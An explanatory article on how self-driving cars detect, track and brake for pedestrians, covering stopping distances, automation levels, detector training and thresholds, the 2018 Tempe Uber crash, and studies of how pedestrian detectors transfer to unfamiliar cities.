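# How self-driving cars learn to brake for pedestrians, and whether they can do it in unfamiliar neighbourhoods

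## What a car has to do to stop for a pedestrian

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of a driver's work, which includes sensing the road, choosing a path and a speed, steering, and braking for pedestrians. Much of this software is built with machine learning. Nobody can write a rule that covers every way a pedestrian might look, so engineers train a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) on recorded driving until its outputs match the answers they want. The recordings come from particular streets in particular cities, and a car that brakes reliably for pedestrians there may not do so in a neighbourhood where it has never driven. Finding out whether it will requires some knowledge of how the car gets from sensor data to braking.

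### From sensor to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph on a city street. A woman 30 metres ahead, and 3 metres to the right of the car's path, steps off the kerb and walks towards the far side at 1.5 metres per second. She will be in the car's path in two seconds, and the car will reach her in 2.7 seconds if it keeps its speed.

The car's sensors first have to detect the pedestrian. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, fits its cars with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* explains that lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add text and colour, such as the state of a traffic light. Radar measures speed directly and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Companies in the industry, including Waymo, have long disagreed about whether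 a car needs all three.

Next, the pedestrian detector, a learned part of the software, marks people in the sensor data. It typically puts a box around the woman, with a position and a confidence score. A single box gives her location at only one instant. To tell that she is moving, and in which direction, the software matches the box with those from earlier frames and keeps a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and type.

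The prediction system extends the pedestrian's track a few seconds into the future. More than one path is usually plausible. She might cross, or she might stop short of the lane and wait for the car to pass. The driving policy, also called the planner, compares these paths with the paths and speeds open to the car and picks a plan. Here the sensible plan is to stay in lane and slow down. A controller then converts the planned speed into brake pressure. Developers train driving policies by having them copy human drivers or by trial and error in simulation.

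The car repeats this sequence many times a second, so it can turn a tentative plan into a firm one as the pedestrian keeps walking. An error in one step also affects the steps that follow. If the detector misses her, the car doesn't track her or predict her path, and the planner treats the road as empty. If the detector locates her correctly but the car wrongly predicts that she will wait at the kerb, it brakes late.

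### Stopping distance

How late is too late is a matter of simple mechanics. Call the car's speed v. Some time t passes between the moment the woman comes within view of the sensors and the moment the brakes take hold, and in that time the car covers a distance v·t at full speed. After that it slows at a constant rate a. It needs v/a seconds to reach a standstill, and its average speed over those seconds is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) while braking. The total is

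d = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) covers 5.6 m during a 0.5-second delay before braking, then 8.9 m while braking at 7 m/s², roughly seven tenths of the acceleration of gravity. The delay and braking rate are round figures for a hard stop on a dry road, chosen for illustration and not measured on any particular car.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance under braking | Total |
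|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.4 m | 3.2 m | 6.6 m |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m |
| 40 mph | 8.9 m | 22.8 m | 31.8 m |
| 45 mph | 10.1 m | 28.9 m | 39.0 m |

When the woman is 30 m away and the car is travelling at 25 mph, it can stop with 15.5 m to spare. The software therefore has about 1.4 seconds to predict what she will do before it must start braking. At 40 mph the car can't stop in time. Even if the software reacts immediately, the car is still moving at about 11 mph when it reaches her.

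Driving more slowly shortens a stop more than braking harder does. From 40 mph, a tenth more braking force shortens the stop by about 2 m, while driving a tenth slower beforehand shortens it by about 5 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Detecting the pedestrian 10 m further away gives the car 10 m more to stop in, whatever its speed. The tyres and the road surface limit how hard the car can brake, and software cannot change that limit. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the stop from 40 mph takes 49 m. Software can influence how far away the car detects a person, how soon it commits to braking, and how fast it is going before anyone appears.

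### Who is responsible for the stop

Products that brake for pedestrians differ in how they divide responsibility between the machine and a person. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sorts them on a scale from 0 to 5, and three of those levels matter here.

Automatic emergency braking is a Level 0 function, which NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* defines as one where a person does all the driving and the system steps in only for a moment. It brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It is now standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. A federal standard that has yet to take effect would require the brakes to act for a vehicle ahead at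 6.2 to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45.3 mph, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031 to comply, two years longer than planned. Its preliminary tests of 2025-model cars had shown that they struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Both results are unsurprising, because a stop from 45 mph takes about 39 m on the assumptions above, and darkness cuts the distance at which a camera can pick out a person.

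At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed continuously, while the human driver must watch the road and remains fully responsible. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that car owners use is a Level 2 system. The driver must stay attentive and is responsible in both the United States and China, according to *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026), from the Tesla-focused news site Teslarati. Tesla has said that it may lift the supervision requirement for some customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. The change would apply only inside the zones where Tesla's own robotaxis run, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, which relays a report by the trade site Electrek.

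The weak point of supervised driving is the supervisor's reaction time. People need time to perceive a danger and move a foot to the brake, and *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* adds that someone watching a system that performs well soon trusts it too much and reacts more slowly. Each extra second of delay adds 11 m to the stopping distance at 25 mph and 18 m at 40 mph. A supervisor who starts to react only after the software has failed to brake for the woman in the example will probably be too late.

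Driverless service is Level 4, meaning the system does all the driving within a limited area and nobody aboard needs to be ready to take over. Waymo has the widest reach in the United States. It operates in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, carries the public in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas. In November it began rides in Santa Monica for employees and their friends and families, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). Tesla's Robotaxi service was running in parts of six metropolitan areas in October, mostly on slower roads. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Robotaxi still has a safety driver, according to UA.News, so the service there is not driverless.

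So far, people have been able to ride in driverless cars but not own them. NHTSA still tells consumers that every vehicle on sale in the United States requires the driver's full attention. That may soon change. Tesla has begun inviting selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel, and aims to deliver the first in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

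### The operating area

The limited area in the definition of Level 4 is technically called the operational design domain, or more plainly the operating area. It consists of the places and conditions in which a system has approval to drive. The California Code of Regulations (2024) includes geography, road type and speed range in it. For example, the company WeRide may drive in San Jose and Santa Clara in daytime, at no more than 50 mph and in weather no worse than light rain, according to the permit list of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026).

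In California a company cannot put driverless cars into service until the California DMV has approved its application. The department's proposed rules, which cover both ordinary cars and heavy trucks, would also require the maker to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the area it has disclosed. A driverless car would therefore enter an unfamiliar district only when the company has extended the area, which companies now do often and in large steps. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 additional square miles across five regions. Tesla's zone in Austin has grown from about 20 square miles in June 2025 to 690 in December 2026, according to Teslarati. Each time, the company is judging that its software will cope with streets where its cars have not yet carried passengers.

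The judgement can turn out wrong, and then the area shrinks. In an August filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said its intended operating area covered all types of road, including freeways, at all speed limits. On 11 November the state barred its driverless cars from every freeway in California because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban did not affect the streets where most people walk, but it suggests that approval to drive somewhere is weak evidence that the cars can drive well there.

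### Separate parts or one network

Engineers built each stage of early self-driving systems separately, from the detector to the planner, with one module for pedestrians, another for tracking cars and a third for traffic lights. This makes failures easier to investigate, because after a near miss an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected objects. But the system loses information each time one stage passes its output to the next. For example, if the detector's output describes a pedestrian only as a box with a speed, it leaves out the fact that she is looking at her phone.

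An end-to-end model is a single network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor data to driving plan. It doesn't have to produce a box around a pedestrian at any point. Training can preserve any image detail that helps the car drive well, including the phone, but finding out why the car did not brake becomes much harder. Waymo gives this difficulty as its reason for rejecting a purely end-to-end design.

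Waymo's system mixes the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model whose first stage combines camera, lidar and radar data. That stage produces a list of objects, as a modular system would, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry learned detail without human-readable labels. A second component, a vision-language model built with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the outputs of both components to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. During training, corrections pass back through the entire chain, as in an end-to-end model. On the road, according to Waymo, a separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. All of this is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include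 how often the checking layer overrides the rest of the system.

The design matters for unfamiliar streets because it affects where the software stores information about streets. This information can be in a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, crossings, signals and speed limits that the car consults as it drives. An engineer can remove the map and measure how much worse the car performs. A network trained on thousands of trips down the same street may have stored similar information in its adjustable values, where it is far harder to find or remove.

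### Two kinds of knowledge

A car uses both general skill and place knowledge to brake for pedestrians. General skill is the ability to recognise a person and yield to them. It should work on any street, because a woman stepping off a kerb looks much the same in Phoenix as in Boston. Place knowledge holds only for a particular street. For example, people may cross in the middle of the block outside a certain shop because the bus stop is opposite, and a car can't learn this by practising recognising pedestrians.

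General skill determines how far away the software marks a person and how quickly it decides to brake. Place knowledge mostly affects v, the speed at which the car arrives. A car that has the shop in its map might approach at 20 mph and can stop from that speed in about 10 m. A car that detects people equally well but has no record of the shop might come down the same street at 30 mph and need nearly 20 m.

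## How the car learns to recognise a pedestrian and predict their path

The car's detector learned to recognise pedestrians from pictures that humans had labelled, and its prediction system learned from recordings of how people moved.

### Training the detector

Training starts with pictures in which someone has drawn a box around every pedestrian. The network processes a picture and produces boxes of its own, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss then measures how far this output is from the human labels. For a detector it has two main parts:

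loss = class error + w × position error

The class error is large when the network gives a real pedestrian a low score or a lamp post a high one. Engineers often use the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer. If the box contains a person, a score of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes count most. The position error grows as the network's box gets further from the human-drawn box. Engineers choose the weight w. After each batch of pictures, the training program adjusts the network's values slightly to reduce the loss.

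Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors this way on CityPersons, a collection of labelled street photographs. They started from networks that could already classify everyday pictures and adjusted them up to 50,000 times, varying the brightness and contrast of the images. For each point in an image, the detectors estimate whether a person is centred there, how tall the person is, and a small correction to the position. The designs date from 2022 or earlier, but newer detectors still learn from labelled boxes in much the same way.

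The labels contain mistakes. KITTI is a widely used set of driving recordings, and *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) documents pedestrians in it who have no box, along with 85 boxes that contain no pedestrian. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives examples of missing boxes, shifted boxes and wrong classes in all four of the datasets it covers. If a pedestrian is unlabelled, the loss penalises the network during training for detecting them. In a test, detecting them counts as a false alarm, and missing them doesn't lower the score. Waymo says it sorts much of its fleet's data with automatic labelling software, which makes far larger training sets practical but passes on the software's errors.

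### Missed people and false alarms

A detector produces many doubtful boxes, so engineers set a confidence threshold and the software discards every box that scores below it. Suppose the street in the example contains three people and two objects that resemble people. The invented scores are 0.95 for a man on the pavement, 0.55 for the woman, 0.30 for a child half hidden behind a parked car, 0.60 for a life-size figure on a poster and 0.28 for a road sign.

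| Threshold | People marked | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Man | Woman, child | None |
| 0.50 | Man, woman | Child | Poster |
| 0.25 | Man, woman, child | None | Poster, sign |

With a threshold of 0.70, the car never brakes for a poster, but it treats the road in front of the woman as empty. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes it mark everyone, but it may then brake hard for no reason and could be hit from behind. No threshold gets all five right, because the poster scores higher than the woman and the child, and only a better detector can fix that.

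Testers usually count a detector's box as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size are exactly at this limit when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians for whom the detector produces no correct box. It means little without the number of false alarms, because a detector could avoid missing anyone by drawing boxes everywhere. Researchers therefore often average the miss rate over nine settings, ranging from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.

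By that measure, the best detector that Feifel and colleagues trained missed 8.8% of pedestrians in the standard CityPersons test, but most people in that test are far from the camera. The researchers separately examined 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 m, their estimate of the distance needed to stop from 19 mph on a slippery road. With the threshold set low enough, no detector missed more than one of them, but all raised many false alarms. Even the detector with the fewest false alarms marked a nonexistent person in roughly every second image. These results are also a best case, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same images they tested it on.

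Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. Three of them show how strongly the miss rate depends on the threshold:

| Detector | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (trained for pedestrians) | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| F2DNet (trained for pedestrians) | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
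| YOLOv12-S (general-purpose) | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

The table doesn't show which detector would suit a car best, because it leaves out false alarms, and a score of 0.5 from one network may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors on average missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. Someone crossing the road in front of a car is usually side-on to it. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by about 21 points on average, compared with about 5 for an eye, ear or nose. A parked car hides a person's hips and legs. These figures may not hold for pictures from other places.

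All these tests use single images, while a car records many each second. The extra images give a detector more chances to see a person, but its misses are not independent, since a parked car that hides a child in one frame also hides the child in the next. A detector that misses one person in five will therefore miss the same person in three consecutive frames more often than the 0.8% of cases expected if its misses were independent.

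### Cameras, lidar and radar together

A camera captures the details that distinguish a person from a post and shows precisely what direction the person is in, but software has to infer distance from the image. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can measure distance at night as well. Radar measures how fast something is moving towards or away from the car, but not sideways, so it registers almost no speed for a pedestrian walking straight across the road. On a test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018, the lidar reached just over 100 m in every direction and the radar reached 180 m in a narrow beam, according to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes.

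The simplest way to combine the sensors is to run a separate detector on each and compare the results. If the camera estimates the woman's distance at 34 m, with a typical error of 4 m, and the lidar estimates it at 30.1 m, with a typical error of 0.1 m, the software can weight each estimate by its reliability and get 30.1 m. But each detector uses only its own sensor's data, so this method can miss a person. A dim shape in the image and a sparse cluster of lidar points might each fall below the detection threshold, even though together they leave little doubt that someone is there.

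A network can instead combine the sensor data before identifying objects in it. Waymo says the first stage of its model, the Sensor Fusion Encoder, combines data across sensors and over time. Evidence too weak to identify an object in one frame can therefore add up over several. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour.

Tesla's cars use only cameras, eight in all, whereas Waymo's fifth-generation car carries 29 cameras, six radars and five lidars, according to Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors. Cost is one of Tesla's reasons for using only cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long criticised lidar as too expensive. Advocates of cameras also point out that people drive by sight.

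Musk's technical objection is that extra sensors create conflicts. *Tesla All In for Computer Vision* reproduces his tweet from April 2021: "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" Tesla began removing radar from its cars the following month, and in 2025 Musk was still arguing that lidar and radar make cars less safe for this reason, according to Electrek (2025). The problem is real, and Claims Journal (2021) reported that drivers of radar-equipped Teslas had complained of abrupt braking on highways beneath bridges. Weighting sensors by reliability settles a disagreement about distance, but it helps much less when one sensor detects an obstacle and another doesn't.

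Waymo draws the opposite conclusion. Its vice-president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all three sensors than with any of them removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Axios gives no figures, and Waymo has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Some former Tesla engineers also feared that raindrops or bright sunlight on a camera would cause basic errors, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*. The Post also reported a rise in crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. That claim is based on interviews, not a count of crashes, and concerns the cars and software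 of 2021.

None of this evidence compares the two approaches on the same streets. Whichever is better overall, lidar has one advantage in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. It measures distance by timing a pulse of light, which works the same way in every city. A camera-only network has to estimate distance from patterns it learned in training, and those estimates could get worse where the streets look different.

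### From detections to a predicted path

The software usually updates the woman's track by projecting her last position forward to the time of the new frame and pairing it with the closest matching box. If no box appears for a frame or two, the software can continue the track at her last known speed.

A longer track gives a better estimate of speed. Suppose the car records ten frames a second and each position may be off by up to 10 cm. The woman moves 15 cm between frames, so an estimate from two consecutive frames could be anywhere from zero to 3.5 metres per second. An estimate from positions one second apart would be between 1.3 and 1.7 metres per second.

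The simplest prediction assumes she keeps walking in a straight line at her current speed. At 1.5 metres per second, she would enter the car's path 0.7 seconds before the car arrives. If the track underestimated her speed by half a metre per second, putting it at 1 metre per second, the software would predict that she enters the path after 3 seconds, just behind the front of the car, and the road would appear clear.

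People also stop, turn back or start running, so predictors use other cues. A person whose body is turned towards the road is more likely to cross. The European pictures that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used are labelled with the angle at which each person faces the camera, and a network can learn to estimate that angle from an image. Predictors can also use the location of a nearby crossing, which the car can get from a high-definition map or its cameras.

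Developers can train the network to predict paths without hand-drawn labels, because the recording already shows where the person went. The network receives the start of a recorded track along with its surroundings, and the loss measures how far the predicted path is from the one the person then took.

Current predictors typically output several possible paths, each with a probability. A single path can mislead badly. Suppose half the people in the woman's position cross and half wait at the kerb. Averaging the two gives a slow walk that nobody takes, which would put her about a metre short of the car's path when the car arrives. The planner would have no reason to brake, although half the time she would be in front of the car. Waymo's description of its decoder leaves out how many paths the model predicts for each pedestrian and how far ahead they extend.

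### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, where there was no crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a safety driver at the wheel. Its software belongs to an earlier generation, but the NTSB's investigation documented in unusual detail what the software computed before the impact.

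| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
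| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 107 m away. A stop from 45 mph takes 39 m on the assumptions used earlier, so the car could have stopped short of her even if it had begun to react as late as about two seconds before impact. The failure was in how the software used the detections to predict her path.

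Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned to its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, it used the goal and predicted travel along the lane. The pedestrian was walking across the lanes the whole time, so neither prediction matched her path.

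The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, that might not have been enough. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent and that it could not prevent it within its braking limits. These capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly braking could build up. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, during which the car withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the software was to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether.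 Because hard braking could not do so, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph. The safety driver had been streaming a television show and had looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was switched off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

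Both sides of the sensor dispute can cite the crash. Radar detected the woman more than five seconds before impact and lidar soon after, while she became visible on the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. That gap may overstate the camera's weakness, because investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than a dashcam video suggested. But radar and lidar disagreed from the start about what she was, and Uber's software handled the disagreement badly.

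The street was also familiar. Uber's software could drive only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and its test cars had travelled this one about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day along about 500 feet of the road, though a nearby event had probably raised the number. This kind of local knowledge was available, but Uber's software had no way to use it when predicting a pedestrian's path.

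Uber changed the design before it resumed testing that December. The new software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal. Uber removed the one-second pause, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and let braking build up four times as fast. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, without the pause, the car would still have struck her at about 35 mph with the old limit on braking build-up and at about 23 mph with the new one.

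Predicting the crossing earlier would have helped far more. When Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the car classified the woman correctly at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied closely, so the result is weak evidence about other crossings. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

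Current designs depend less on rules of this kind. In Waymo's model, the decoder receives learned detail about each object as well as its class, so a change of label need not erase what the sensors recorded a moment earlier. A learned predictor also needs no written rule about crosswalks, because it can learn from recordings of people crossing mid-block. But if such crossings were rare in the cities where it was trained, it may underestimate their probability in a neighbourhood where they are common.

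## How well pedestrian detection carries over to new places

The detector could have the same weakness as the predictor, and miss more people where the light, clothing or background differs from its training pictures. Researchers measure this with cross-dataset tests, in which they train a detector on pictures from one collection of streets and test it on pictures from another, with no further training.

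These tests are easy to misread because some collections of pictures are harder than others. If a detector misses 10% of people in the city where it trained and 20% in a second city, the second city may simply have more people half hidden behind parked cars. A fair comparison uses the same test pictures for detectors trained on different pictures.

### From one dataset to another

*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) gave early evidence that a detector misses more pedestrians when it is trained on one collection of images and tested on another. The detector was a decision forest, a large set of simple rules about edges and colours, of the kind used before neural networks took over. When tested on Caltech, a collection of street video from Los Angeles, it missed 34.8% of pedestrians after training on Caltech itself, 50.2% after training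 on a collection called INRIA, and 61.2% after training on KITTI. Training on INRIA, a small set of photographs taken in cities, on beaches and in mountains, gave better results than training on KITTI, even though KITTI and Caltech both come from cameras on cars. The researchers concluded that a few varied pedestrians are more useful for training than many similar ones.

Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, repeated the exercise with neural networks. They trained detectors on Caltech or on CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in and around Germany, and tested each one on both. The table shows two general-purpose detectors, which can learn any class of object, and three that specialise in pedestrians. The miss rates are averages over the usual nine false-alarm settings, for people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

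| Detector | Caltech test, trained on Caltech | Caltech test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons test, trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| BGCNet (specialised) | 4.1% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| CSP (specialised) | 5.0% | 12.1% | 11.0% | 43.7% |
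| ALFNet (specialised) | 6.1% | 17.8% | 12.0% | 47.3% |

All five detectors missed more people when they were trained on one collection and tested on the other. BGCNet did best when trained and tested on the same collection, but Cascade R-CNN beat it in both cross-collection tests.

Hasan and colleagues blame the specialised designs, which build in assumptions suited to one collection, such as the typical proportions of a pedestrian's box. To check this, they compared an older Faster R-CNN with and without adaptations for pedestrians. On Caltech, the adapted version had a lower miss rate after training there (8.7% against 12.2%) but a higher one after training on CityPersons (21.1% against 17.6%). That supports their explanation, but the adapted version still did better when both were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Some of the difference in the table also comes from the underlying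 networks. When the researchers gave CSP the same network as Cascade R-CNN, its miss rate on Caltech after training on CityPersons fell from 12.1% to 10.1%, much closer to Cascade R-CNN's 8.8%.

### Why varied training pictures help

The training images mattered more than the detector's design. Caltech has about 43,000 images but only 1,273 different people, because most of the images are successive frames of the same video. CityPersons has only about 3,000 training images, but they show more than 19,000 people. Detectors trained only on Caltech did very badly in the German cities, whatever their design.

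Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022) extended the study in *Pedestrian Detection*, and their results give the clearest example of the benefit of varied training data. They trained Cascade R-CNN on EuroCity Persons, the larger European collection that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, and tested it on CityPersons. It missed 10.9% of people, slightly fewer than after training on CityPersons itself. This was an easy transfer, though, because both collections are European and were recorded with similar cameras.

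The detector did much worse in the reverse direction. It missed 6.9% of people in EuroCity Persons when trained on that dataset, but 17.4% when trained on the smaller CityPersons. For people only 50 to 75 pixels tall, the miss rate rose from 12.6% to 40.5%. People look small in an image mostly because they are far away, so a car using the detector trained on CityPersons would often detect a pedestrian later and have less room to stop.

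Training on pictures from outside driving also helped in some cases. CrowdHuman is a collection of web photographs with about 23 people in each. After training only on CrowdHuman, Cascade R-CNN missed 3.4% of people on Caltech, about half its miss rate after training on Caltech itself. On the two European collections, however, training only on web photographs gave worse results than training on local street pictures. The best results came from training in two stages, first on Wider Pedestrian, a large mixed collection that includes surveillance images, and then on EuroCity Persons. This brought the miss rate down to 2.5% on Caltech and 9.7% on CityPersons, both lower than with local training, even though the detector had not trained on either collection.

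Small figures in the Caltech pictures were an exception. The detector missed 9.9% of them after the two-stage training, compared with 7.4% after training on Caltech. The overall miss rate can therefore improve while detection gets worse at the distances where early warning matters most.

Varied training data may matter even more for the compact networks that suit a car's limited computing power. Hasan and colleagues fitted Cascade R-CNN with a small network called MobileNet. When trained on EuroCity Persons alone, it missed 19.1% of people on CityPersons, compared with 10.9% for the full-size network. When trained first on Wider Pedestrian and then on EuroCity Persons, it missed 11.4%.

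### Newer detectors, and a move from Singapore to Boston

All those detectors date from 2022 or earlier. Many newer ones start from large vision models already trained on huge numbers of pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one such model and finds that object detectors built on it match or beat the best existing designs with little extra work. Because wide training helped the older detectors so much, the newer ones may lose less accuracy in an unfamiliar city, but there is little direct evidence of this.

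The closest test was a 2026 traffic-camera competition whose organisers hid both the training and the test pictures from the entrants. Pham, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection*, won it with a detector first trained on about 40,000 traffic images from other collections. For the first few rounds of training, they gave every object the same label so that the network learned shapes before it learned classes.

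The competition scored detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a measure from 0 to 100 that accounts for missed objects and false alarms across all confidence thresholds and is averaged over the classes of object. The winner scored 47.5, 24.3 points above the baseline. A version that used only grey images scored 46.6, so colour, which varies with the camera and the street lighting, added little. But the cameras were fixed to the street, the score mixed vehicles with people, and some of the test pictures came from the training city. *MV2GF* (2026) focuses on pedestrians and tests a detector, built on a large pretrained model, on camera layouts absent from its training, but it also uses fixed cameras, several at a time.

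CityTransfer-Bench is closer to what a self-driving car faces. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built it from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data recorded with the same sensor layout in Singapore and Boston. They trained a camera-based detector on three districts of Singapore and tested it in Boston's Seaport.

| Training data | mAP in Boston |
|---|---|
| Singapore and Boston | 16.5 |
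| Singapore only | 10.2 |
| Singapore, plus generated pictures in the style of Boston | 13.1 |

Without Boston in its training data, the detector lost 38% of its score. Some of that loss came from training on less data, because the remaining Singapore data made up less than half of the total. Another experiment suggests that the amount of data mattered less than where it came from. Halving the real pictures while keeping the generated ones lowered the score only from 13.1 to 12.5, though the generated pictures may have made that drop smaller.

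The third row of the table shows how much of the loss came from appearance. Qian and colleagues used an image generator to redraw Singapore scenes with Boston's buildings, vegetation and light, leaving every road and object in place. That recovered nearly half the lost score. With the generator set to Singapore's style instead, the detector scored 11.2, so most of the benefit depended on matching the new city. The method needs video from the new city but no labels, and a company can collect it by sending cars with human drivers before it launches the service.

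CityTransfer-Bench has no separate result for pedestrians, so it doesn't show whether their detection worsened more or less than that of cars and traffic cones. Even the higher score is low, so this detector is a poor stand-in for a commercial one. Moving from Singapore to Boston is also a much bigger change than a robotaxi service's usual expansion into the next suburb.

### Lidar

A network that uses lidar still has to learn which clusters of points are people, and those clusters vary with the sensor. *From Dataset to Real-world* (2025) notes that nuScenes used a 32-beam lidar, while Waymo's public dataset used a 64-beam lidar and four additional units. Fewer beams generally mean fewer rows of points on a person at the same distance. Objects also vary by place. *3DLabelProp* (2025) contrasts a German lorry with an American one, but it treats a change of sensor as a far bigger problem for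 lidar than for cameras.

Tests that move lidar networks between datasets usually change the city and the sensor together. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), networks transferred much better between the Waymo and nuScenes datasets than when KITTI was involved. These networks classified individual lidar points rather than detecting whole people, so the results can't be converted into a miss rate for pedestrians. The results also probably understate how well a robotaxi company's networks would transfer, because the company uses the same lidar in the next city.

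Estimating motion seems to carry over to new places more easily than recognising what an object is. *UniFlow* (2025) estimates how each lidar point moves between frames. Training on three datasets at once improved those estimates, even on a fourth that the network had never seen. For lidar object detection, pooling datasets can instead give worse results than training on one, perhaps because their labels conflict. For example, nuScenes, unlike Waymo, leaves the rider out of a bicycle's box. If this difference between motion and recognition holds more widely, a car in a new city could measure that something is moving into its path even when it can't tell what the thing is, which would have been enough to justify braking in Tempe.

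### Children

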